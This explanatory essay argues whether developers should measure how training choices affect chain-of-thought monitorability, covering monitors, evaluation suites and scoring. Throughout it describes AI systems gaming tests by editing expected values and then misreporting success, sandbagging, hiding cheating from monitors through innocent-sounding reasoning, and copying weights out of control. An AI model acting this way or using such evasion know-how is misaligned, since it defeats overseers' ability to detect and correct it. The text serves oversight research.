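# Should AI developers test how their training choices affect chain-of-thought monitorability before release?

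## Reasoning models, their chains of thought and the monitors that read them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers a question or takes an action. The CoT may be a few words long or run to thousands, and it tends to include plans, arithmetic, mistakes and corrections. Since most of it is in ordinary language, a developer can read it, or have another model read it, for signs that the model is cheating or sabotaging its task. The person or model that reads it is called a monitor. CoT monitorability is how well a monitor can use the CoT to identify properties of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

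Researchers adopted chain-of-thought reasoning because models solve harder problems when they work step by step. The chance to oversee models by reading that reasoning was a side benefit. A developer who changes how a model learns, to make it cheaper or more capable, may therefore make its chain of thought less revealing without meaning to, and perhaps without noticing. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

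### How developers make a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a developer shows a neural network an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting network writes fluent human language because that is what it learned to predict, and this is the main reason people can read a chain of thought.

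Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task many times. A grader (a short program, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make what the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The chain of thought is part of the attempt, so ways of writing it that tend to lead to high scores also become more likely, whether or not the grader reads it.

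Reasoning models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards", as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These rewards come from an objective check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes how, with R1-Zero in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples. The model began writing chains of thought anyway.

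How much a chain of thought reveals depends a lot on whether the grader is shown only the final result, only the chain of thought, or both. If the grader is shown only the result, Korbak and colleagues point out, the only pressure on the chain of thought is to help reach a correct answer. The developer leaves it unscored, much like the numbers passed between the network's layers. The text can then contain things the model has learned to keep out of its visible answers, such as an intention to cheat, which is why it is worth monitoring.

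A grader that reads the chain of thought puts direct pressure on it, because the reward then depends on what the chain of thought contains. Developers can have good reasons to do this. They might want shorter reasoning, which costs less to run, or valid steps, a consistent style or no offensive content. Rewarding good reasoning might even make a model safer. But a model that loses reward for writing about misbehaviour may learn to misbehave without writing about it. Even when the grader reads only the answer, training can still change the reasoning, because much the same weights produce both.

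### One coding agent, three monitors

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a broken date-conversion function and 40 automatic tests, and tells it to make the tests pass. The agent repairs most of the function, but one test, on leap years, keeps failing. After several tries, the agent opens the test file, changes the answer the test expects, reruns the tests and reports that all 40 pass. If this happens during training and the grader checks only whether the tests pass, the attempt gets full marks and the model becomes a little more likely to do the same next time.

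Suppose also that just before the edit the chain of thought contains the remark "Still can't get leap years right. Simplest to change what the test expects." Whether a monitor catches the agent depends on what the monitor can read. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model it released that September, distinguishes three kinds of monitor. All three see the inputs, such as the company's request.

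| Monitor | What it reads in this case | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only | The commands, the edit to the test file, the test results, the final message | Whether the agent cheated or took the test to be wrong |
| CoT-only | The remark about changing what the test expects | Whether the agent then made the edit, and what it told the company |
| Full-context | All of the above | Very little, though a monitor can still misjudge what it reads |

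Programmers sometimes correct mistakes in tests, so the edit alone proves nothing. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive actions would be detectable without the chain of thought. It is more worried about less visible failures such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test or on safety research. A poor result alone doesn't show whether the model could have done better.

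Detection also depends on how the remark is worded. If the chain of thought had been "This expected value looks out of date, updating it", a CoT-only monitor would have found nothing to flag. To flag the change, a full-context monitor would have had to detect that nothing in the files supported the claim.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes a real counterpart to this case. The researchers gave models coding tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, for instance because the required running time was unachievable. If the tests passed, the model must have subverted them, so the researchers could tell without reading its reasoning. In one sample, the chain of thought included the admission that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating" (monkey patching means altering existing code while a program runs).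 In another, the model hacked the tests, wrote nothing about doing anything improper, and told the user that it had implemented the fix.

Guan and colleagues use the three kinds of monitor for different purposes. The CoT-only monitor mainly measures how much the chain of thought reveals by itself. The action-only monitor was probably the usual kind before reasoning models existed, and it indicates how well developers could still monitor models if chains of thought stopped being informative. OpenAI uses the full-context monitor, which Guan and colleagues call "all-messages", for actual surveillance.

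A working monitoring system has several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes first, which are classifiers that read the network's internal numbers instead of its text. The later layers are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and, last, human responders. Once a monitor flags an action, the developer can block it, substitute a safer one or hold it for closer review.

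### Why hard tasks leave a written trail

Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer. To produce one token, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, each of which can use the results of earlier layers but not later ones. When each step of a calculation depends on the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take before it produces the token.

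A model can get around this limit by writing. It writes an intermediate result as a token, and on the next pass all the layers can process that token, starting from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 1,000 steps in strict sequence. Even if each layer could complete a whole step, the model would have to write down intermediate results at least nine times before reaching the answer. The chain of thought thus serves as what Korbak and colleagues call working memory.

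Korbak and colleagues conclude that for sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must write out some of its reasoning in its chain of thought, and that by default humans can understand what it writes. Only the need to write follows from the architecture. Researchers observe that current models write readably, which Korbak and colleagues credit to pretraining on human text, but a model could in principle come to use words with private meanings. A model might also write out the difficult technical steps but not its purpose, so the chain of thought may not include the incriminating part.

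A model can do an easy task in a single forward pass, without writing out any reasoning. Models often write some anyway because of a tendency they acquired in training, and this helps monitors catch a fair amount of misbehaviour. But the tendency can fade, and a more capable model might override it. Guan and colleagues found chains of thought that failed to reveal misbehaviour in only one group of their misbehaviour tests, where the model lacked the tools or information it needed. The model misbehaved in these tasks by claiming to have done the work or by not mentioning the failure, neither of which takes any planning. In the other groups, the misses they examined seemed to come from mistakes in labelling what the model had done.

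Changing one line of a test file is also easy. The hypothetical coding agent had to write out its reasoning because it struggled for so long with leap years, and it included the telltale remark because it was already writing. An agent that went straight for the test file might have left no such remark.

So the protection that comes from working memory covers only misbehaviour that is hard to carry out, and nobody has settled whether the gravest harms are that hard. Korbak and colleagues think many of them are. They cite sabotage and a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control, both of which require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They grant that some dangerous actions will take little reasoning, especially as people hand more high-stakes work to AI systems. They also expect the protection to cover less misbehaviour as models learn to do more reasoning internally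 before writing anything.

### Two meanings of "before release"

Developers test intermediate versions of a model during training, then let their own staff use it, often as a coding agent, before offering it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists checks that run across these stages: fixed sets of tests, monitoring of training and staff use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour.

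"Before release" can therefore mean before staff start using a model or before the public does, which may be months later. Damage can happen in that gap or even earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. For Astra, OpenAI then introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, and an initial period of restricted access before more staff could use the model as a coding agent.

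Internal use also produces evidence that tests do not. Also in July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on limited staff use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. The trial revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it learned. A rule requiring all evaluation to finish before any staff member used the model would have prevented OpenAI from getting this evidence, and a rule that applied only at the public launch would have come too late to prevent harm inside the company.

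Some proposals apply before release, to internal prototypes and to training itself. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants outside evaluators to report on how the architecture of companies' models affects monitorability, including internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its aim is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI admits that making them equally rigorous for AI will be difficult.

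### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI published Astra's on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model. The card outlines the model's training and reports how the model handles harmful requests, how well it resists attempts to trick it, how it behaves as an agent, how well monitors can read it, and how close it comes to dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. It includes findings from an outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute. Within a month, OpenAI had added caveats about its alignment tests, corrected some figures on a health benchmark and attached appendices on related products.

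A card of this kind gives outsiders something to check and dispute, but they can read it only after the developer has decided to release the model.

A different document, the safety framework, governs decisions of that sort. In it, a developer publishes rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before anyone uses it or the company releases it. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model still under development reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model. Astra reached Critical for hacking, so the framework applied to staff use of the model as well as to its public launch.

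OpenAI administers these rules itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside law has also begun to affect the process. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026).

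## What developers are asked to evaluate, and the argument for it

### The 2025 position paper

Korbak and colleagues set out the proposal in a position paper published in July 2025. Just over half of its 41 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and the others worked at organizations such as Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. One author is Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Four other researchers endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit any company to anything.

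Korbak and colleagues make three recommendations to developers. One is to work with other researchers towards standardised evaluations that show when chains of thought are "sufficiently monitorable". They don't specify what counts as sufficient, partly because that depends on more than the monitor's accuracy. For example, a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again.

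Once credible evaluations exist, developers should run them periodically and report the results, methods and limitations in system cards. They may stop if the evaluations demonstrably lack safety value for their purposes. When deciding whether to train or deploy a model, they "should consider" monitorability alongside other evidence, such as how well their monitors perform and how prone the model is to misbehave.

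The paper's wording becomes more tentative closer to the release decision, and its examples all use "might". A developer might consider whether to proceed with an architecture that has no monitorable chain of thought, and explain the choice in the system card if it deploys the model. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might prefer to return to an earlier saved version. But if rewarding good reasoning made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable, the developer might accept the loss. A company could therefore follow the paper exactly and still release a less monitorable model, as long as it had weighed the decline.

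Korbak and colleagues deliberately kept the wording loose because they worried that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out better safety methods. They also made no recommendation on whether to show chains of thought to users. If they were shown, users might report problems, but developers would be under pressure to make the reasoning look safe.

Pachocki and a fellow author, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, agreed on the text but not on how to apply it. In September 2026, they were on opposite sides of a public argument about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

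### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, followed in January with an *Issue Brief* (2026) that recommends four norms. Two of them resemble the position paper's requests: developers should publish evaluation results "as appropriate" once standard evaluations exist, and should use the scores to guide decisions about algorithms, data and architectures.

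The other two are defaults for building a model when all else is equal. Developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". They should also prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, at least until researchers can get similar insight by interpreting a network's internal numbers.

But all else is rarely equal, because developers adopt a new architecture to gain something. The Forum's example is an easy case, in which a developer rejects a change that would make the model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible. The brief gives no guidance on a large gain in capability that comes with a moderate loss of monitorability, the trade-off that will probably tempt developers most.

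The Forum also states that several of the recommendations are "simply one consideration among many" and that other considerations may override them. Its example is again rewarding good reasoning, which future research might show to be the right approach even if it degrades monitorability.

### How safety researchers came to want the reasoning left alone

Process supervision rewards a model for good reasoning steps, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Some safety researchers favoured process supervision for years before others began to warn against it. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on school maths problems in 2022. When they added reinforcement learning on final answers to a model trained on worked solutions, it got fewer answers wrong but made somewhat more errors in its steps, though that increase was not statistically significant. They suggested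 that process supervision might produce understandable reasoning because it selects for steps that people understand.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, and found that the safer method, process supervision, also gave better results in maths. Anthropic also hoped that people would keep understanding AI systems that had to justify each step to them.

With reasoning models, many researchers came to prefer not penalizing the chain of thought during training. OpenAI describes it as a private space where the model learns through reinforcement learning that it can think whatever it wants without punishment. Without such penalties, training gives the model less incentive to hide its reasoning.

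In the online discussion of the position paper, one commenter gave several reasons for the change. The commenter said that outcome supervision had worked better and had not yet made reasoning opaque the way supporters of process supervision had feared it would. It had led to plenty of cheating, but the cheating was fairly easy to see in the chain of thought, provided nobody trained against it.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's senior authors, doubted that there had ever been a consensus to reverse. He remembered many people at OpenAI favouring outcome rewards for safety reasons, to keep pressure off the chain of thought. He could think of perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands, who were keen on process supervision for safety reasons. Shah was still keen on it himself, and thought the choice mattered most for long tasks with no clear measure of success.

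The commenter also argued that developers will probably break a safety rule against a particular training method once the method becomes useful enough, and that "don't optimise against the chain of thought" might fare no better than earlier rules. The commenter therefore approved of the paper's approach, which asks developers to weigh the downsides of such methods. Someone else replied that these rules are worth defending even if developers eventually break them.

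Recent work gives another reason to be careful about a flat ban on rewarding the chain of thought. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It involves no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on, which had become less monitorable through compression, training that taught the model to evade a monitor, and training on synthetic documents, respectively. If it also works on the largest models, a ban would prevent developers from using it to repair monitorability, whereas a duty to measure the effects would not.

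### Scoring, comparing, publishing and deciding

A call for developers to "evaluate monitorability" can mean four different things, and a developer could do some of them without the others.

A developer could score the finished model. Suppose a new model gets 78 out of 100 on a monitorability test and its predecessor got 85. The new score is useful to the staff who set up monitors for the new model. But they can't tell from it why the score fell, because the new model probably differs from the old one in its data, size and amount of reinforcement learning.

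To find the cause, the developer has to measure the effect of a particular decision. It could train two versions, identical except that one is penalized for long reasoning, and score both. If the version without the penalty gets 84, the penalty explains most of the fall. OpenAI did something similar after it discovered that some of its graders had accidentally been reading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI tracked its monitorability score through the parts of training that the mistake affected. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, it also reran the training.

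The position paper's abstract urges developers to "consider the impact of development decisions", but none of its recommendations explicitly requires a comparison of this kind. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) comes closer. One of its suggestions is that companies estimate how much a new architecture or training method raises no-CoT capability (how hard a task the model can do without writing any reasoning) and compare that with the gain in overall capability. If the ratio of no-CoT gain to overall gain was much higher than it had been for past models, the method would deserve suspicion even if the new model was better at everything.

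A developer could run all these tests and keep the results to itself, so publication is a separate request. Such a request constrains what developers report but not what they do, as Davies and Bearman (2026) acknowledge of their own proposal in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Publication can also expose trade secrets, particularly about architecture. Redwood Research thinks outside evaluators could verify a company's figures without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

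The most demanding request is that a bad result should block or change a release. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online proposal and debate, includes a version of this request ("neuralese" is reasoning in a network's internal numbers instead of in words). Companies would let their own staff use a model only if testers had tried hard to get it to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, and had not succeeded. The monitor could use any interpretability technique the company uses in practice. The rule would therefore not depend on how the company trained the model. A company that failed the test could improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor.

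One participant in the same debate replies that by then it would be too late. People would have put months of work into the model and would have strong reasons to ship it. They would argue over whether the testers had tried too hard, or whether a better monitor was good enough. Going back to an older architecture would mean paying for the training run again, so the company would probably settle for a little extra training to patch the problem. This participant would prefer an additional commitment on architecture, made before anyone has invested much. But nobody gives up a promising design without evidence that it does harm, and that evidence may not exist until someone has trained a model.

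Redwood Research's proposal offers a partial solution. Companies would publish in advance how they plan to trade performance against monitorability, and which test results would convince them that a suspect architecture is acceptable. Outsiders could then compare the company's decision with a policy written before the results were known.

### Hard cases of a "development decision"

Rewarding a model for polite reasoning is the clearest case, because it puts direct pressure on the chain of thought and the developer can train a comparison model without that reward. Even here, the word "decision" is too narrow, because OpenAI put the same kind of pressure on the chain of thought by grading it accidentally. A requirement should cover what happened in training, intended or not.

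Grading only the answers is harder to evaluate because it is the normal practice and has no obvious alternative to compare it with. Its effects also vary. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that answer-only rewards can make models more monitorable early in training, but that this depends strongly on the training data.

Other effects may take several training runs to appear. If a developer uses a CoT monitor to find the tasks on which its models cheat, and then fixes those tasks, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind the monitor missed. Korbak and colleagues liken this risk to evolutionary pressure. No single comparison would reveal it. A developer can reasonably be expected to score saved versions of a model for monitorability during training, and to test large changes in the data.

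A length penalty falls between these cases. The grader counts tokens without evaluating their content, but the model may save tokens by leaving out steps that a monitor needs. Developers could test this fairly easily by training with penalties of several strengths and seeing where monitorability starts to fall.

Recurrent depth is an architecture that passes the same text through some of its layers several times. In the earlier illustration, a 100-layer model has to write down intermediate results nine times to get through 1,000 steps. If the text goes through half of those layers four times, the model can do 250 steps before it writes anything, and it needs only three written results. Choosing this architecture is a large development decision, but a developer makes it before pretraining, and a full comparison would require a second model of the same size. The developer could train small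 versions of both designs instead. It could also calculate what Redwood Research calls opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest run of steps the model can take without writing anything readable. That figure depends on the design and needs no test of behaviour, but it shows only the maximum the architecture permits, which the model may not reach.

Training on other models' reasoning raises a different difficulty. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that an OpenAI team found model-generated data can increase CoT controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. A developer that deliberately trains on another model's reasoning can leave that data out of a comparison run, but it has far less control over other models' reasoning that is mixed into the data it collects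 from the web.

Last, a developer may train a larger model. The same team found that pretrained models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it out, so monitorability may fall even if the developer never puts pressure on the chain of thought. Asking the developer to measure the effect of the decision to scale would be odd, because the alternative is a weaker model that nobody intends to build. But the developer can still measure how capable each generation of models is without a chain of thought and forecast the trend.

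It makes sense, then, to ask developers for a direct comparison when they change a reward, add a large new source of data or adopt a new architecture, using small models where full-size ones would cost too much. For scale and the slow effects of ordinary training, regular scores are about all developers can be expected to provide. They will need those scores anyway, because small losses accumulate. If five changes each lowered the score by two points on a test with a margin of error of three, each might pass as harmless, but the finished model would score ten points lower.

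### The argument and what would defeat it

Korbak, who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, said in a talk that most policies in this area involve complex trade-offs, but that developing measures of monitorability and using them in training and deployment decisions seem "robustly good", without significant downsides. This is easier to accept for developing the measures than for using them, because a developer who changes a decision based on a score gives up whatever the other choice would have brought. The full argument, which extends to a binding rule, has five premises.

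1. Readable reasoning helps people catch serious misbehaviour. This would be false if the worst actions took too little thought to leave a written trace, or if capable models left the incriminating part out. It would also lose most of its force if monitors that see only actions caught nearly as much.

2. Development decisions change how much the reasoning reveals. If monitorability depended almost entirely on how hard the task is, or fell with growing capability however developers trained their models, they would have little to choose between.

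3. Developers can measure the change before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs of weakening from tests that the UK institute ran before deployment, so some measurement is possible at that stage. The premise requires more than that. Results on test tasks have to carry over to real use, including cases in which a model is trying not to get caught. The effect also has to appear in time. A new architecture might leave the first model about as monitorable as the last and only make later ones decline faster, in which case developers could need several generations to notice.

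4. Acting on the measurement is worth its cost. It might not be if the more monitorable model were much less capable or much more expensive to run, or if keeping it monitorable meant giving up training that would make it behave better. A cheap repair would weaken the premise too. If a stage like Bakker and Anwar's could restore what an earlier decision had damaged, the developer would have no need to reverse that decision.

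5. Developers will not do all this reliably without a rule. Neither the position paper nor the Forum's brief contains this premise, since both address developers who choose to comply. The usual argument for it is competition: a company that pays to keep its models monitorable may lose ground to one that doesn't. Voluntary evaluation also relies on employees who feel free to report bad news. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them, claim that the way it did so left former colleagues afraid to speak. On the other side, companies have reasons of their own to want working monitors, because their own staff use these models first and an agent that misbehaves unseen can damage the company itself. If that interest proved strong enough, the premise would be false.

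The premises don't all support the same conclusion. If only the last premise is false, developers should still run the evaluations, but a law would add little. If monitorability can't be measured reliably, the argument for scores and thresholds fails, but the argument for the Forum's defaults on training and architecture still holds, because developers can follow them without a reliable test.

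## How monitorability is defined and measured

To compare the monitorability of two versions of a model, a developer needs a definition precise enough to produce a number. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. These properties can be harmless, such as whether the model used a particular theorem.

A monitorability score depends on both the model, which has to write down the relevant information, and the monitor, which has to understand it. A developer who switches to a better monitor may therefore measure higher monitorability in a model that hasn't changed.

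### Four properties that resemble monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought leaves out part of the computation, so it isn't fully faithful, but a monitor capable of basic multiplication can still follow every step. The researchers care about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability, partly because measuring it would require comparing the text with the network's real reasoning, which nobody can yet reliably read from the network's internal numbers.

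Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. In the earlier coding example, the innocent-sounding remark about an out-of-date test value was legible but useless to a CoT-only monitor.

CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about how its chain of thought is written and what it contains. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tests this by pairing ordinary benchmark problems with instructions such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. No frontier model in the study complied more than 15.4% of the time. These scores don't directly measure monitorability, because a model can reason in lowercase on request without hiding anything, and one that fails every such instruction may still be hard to monitor, for instance if its developer rewarded it for leaving out incriminating remarks.

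A model's no-CoT capability determines how much reasoning it can leave unwritten, but the model may write out more than it needs to. For example, a model that could plan a simple cheat without written reasoning may still write out the plan, and a monitor can then catch it.

### Unfaithful reasoning can still give a model away

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, provides some of the best-known evidence against trusting chains of thought. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, or made-up metadata containing the answer. When a hint influenced a model's choice, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to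 exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Those models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. Young tested 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with the same six kinds of hint and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

These figures also depend on how faithfulness is measured. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A keyword search gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, and adding a panel of AI judges raised it to 82.6%. A stricter AI judge, which required the hint to have played a real part in the reasoning, gave 69.7%. For one model, two of the methods differed by about 30 percentage points. A higher figure in another study than Anthropic's 39% is therefore not enough to conclude that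 models have become more honest.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this whole approach, arguing that failing to mention a hint isn't the same as being unfaithful. Equating the two assumes that a network's internal computation could be written out as a neat series of steps.

This dispute matters less for monitoring than it might seem. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, directly tested whether a monitor could tell what a model had done. The researchers took maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue. For comparison, they collected honest attempts at problems the model could sometimes solve by itself. They gave the monitor, another language model, the problem,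 the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue.

METR reports that the detector caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and correctly passed 96.2% of the honest ones. It did nearly as well on clues simple enough for the models to understand without writing anything, which are the ones they most often fail to acknowledge.

A monitor needs only enough evidence to tell a guilty case from an innocent one, not a true account of everything that went on in the network. In one of METR's invented examples, the model is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it dreamt it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 16 and 7 and answers 23. The dream is made up, but the arithmetic shows that the answer came from the clue. Likewise, a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if no derivation comes before it.

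METR's figures may somewhat overstate monitorability, because METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. The detector also had the advantage of looking for one particular thing.

### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (ICML 2026) applies the same idea to a much wider range of behaviour. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, each a task with its tools and grading, and sorted the evaluations into three types.

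In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's input and see whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reuses six of the evaluations and describes several tests of this kind. One adds a suggested answer to a science question. Another gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, and a third adds stored information about the user that might sway the model's advice. The researchers also run each question without the change, so they know how much difference it makes.

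A process test uses a problem that has only a few valid solutions. For a physics question, experts list the theorems that each solution requires, and the monitor has to work out from the chain of thought which theorems the model applied. If the answer is right, the model presumably used one of the listed solutions, so the monitor should be able to identify it. But if the model finds a valid solution that the experts missed, it will seem less monitorable than it is, and this will happen more often as models get better at maths and physics.

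An outcome-property test starts with a property of the model's output that researchers can check. The impossible coding tasks described earlier are one example. In another, the model gets a question about a missing chart. The monitor has to predict from the reasoning whether the model will admit the chart is missing or give a misleading answer, and a separate grader checks what the model did.

Outcome-property tests most closely resemble a monitor's everyday work, but they need reliable labels. If researchers try to make a coding task impossible by requiring a much shorter program than a human wrote, a strong model may still find a legitimate solution. The test will then label that solution as cheating and penalize a monitor that correctly does not flag it.

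OpenAI also grouped the tests by subject. Some cover ordinary problem-solving, and others cover flattery of the user, bias, or misbehaviour such as lying and cheating. OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general, with one clear exception. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a set of moral judgements in which the model may give in to the user's opinion.

### Turning a monitor's verdicts into a score

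OpenAI's main measure is called g-mean². It is the true positive rate (the share of bad cases the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of clean cases it lets through):

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

| Monitor | Bad cases caught | Clean cases passed | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good monitor | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
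| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Simple accuracy would be misleading because misbehaviour is usually rare. If a model cheats in 10 runs out of 1,000, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its g-mean² is zero. A monitor that flags runs at random can't score above 0.25, however often it flags, so 0.25 is the baseline for judging a weak monitor.

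The measure gives missed cheats and false alarms equal weight, but a company using the monitor might care more about one than the other. In the same 1,000 runs, the good monitor in the table would catch 8 of the 10 cheats and raise 99 false alarms. A monitor that caught 90% of cheats and passed 80% of clean runs would also score 0.72, but it would catch 9 cheats and raise 198 false alarms. A developer should therefore publish both rates. Readers should also check whether a paper uses g-mean² or its square root, g-mean, which is 0.85 for the good monitor and 0.5 for a coin toss.

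Process tests have no clean cases, because they contain only correct answers, all of which should have used a listed solution. So for these tests, Van Deventer and colleagues report only the share of solutions the monitor found.

Intervention tests are harder to score because nobody can be sure what caused any single answer. Suppose a model picks option C in 20 of 100 runs, then in 50 of 100 after researchers add a hint for C. About 20 of those 50 answers would probably have been C anyway. The hint accounts for at least the other 30, but researchers can't tell which 30.

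The usual solution is to give the monitor the benefit of the doubt. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out a formula of this kind, and OpenAI's measure uses the same underlying ratio. If p₀ is the rate of C answers without the hint and p₁ the rate with it, the smallest share of C answers that the hint can explain is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

which here is 30/50, or 0.6. Researchers take the share of the 50 answers that the monitor flags, divide it by R, and cap the result at 1. A monitor that flags 24 of the 50 gets 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. One that flags 30 or more gets full marks, even if it picked the wrong 30.

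*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) emphasizes that the score is only an estimate of how well the monitor detects answers the hint caused. The score also leaves out cases in which a hint shapes the reasoning but not the answer. For example, a model that uses the hint to confirm what it already thought would count as unaffected.

### How much the chain of thought adds

A high score doesn't show that the chain of thought helps a monitor if the monitor could do as well without it, so OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought with monitors that saw only actions. In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better. As monitors reasoned for longer, their performance also improved faster when they could see the chain of thought.

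Young's hint tests gave a similar result. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of final answers.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) provides a check from outside OpenAI, although OpenAI gave METR access to the reasoning. Agents carried out a software task while secretly doing a second one, such as installing a program with a known security flaw. METR set each monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the secret task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average if they could not see its reasoning and 80% of the time if they could. Seeing the reasoning therefore raised g-mean² from roughly 0.49 to 0.76.

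For Claude Sonnet 4.5, seeing the reasoning made much less difference. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and monitors already caught it very often without them. So the benefit depends on the model and on how much of its reasoning the monitor can read. The agents also weren't trained to hide their plans, and many acted blatantly. Seeing the reasoning might help less with an agent that had learned to disguise it.

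OpenAI tried to get more information from the chain of thought by asking models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint they were given. This helped monitors more when they could read the model's new reasoning than when they could read only its reply. Comparisons between models therefore need to specify whether the researchers asked follow-up questions.

### The open-source release and a decline that wasn't there

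In April 2026, OpenAI released the code for computing g-mean² and most of the datasets in its suite. It held back evaluations that use private or restricted data. It also added results for older models, including o3 and GPT-5, to their system cards, and promised to keep reporting scores as long as CoT monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy.

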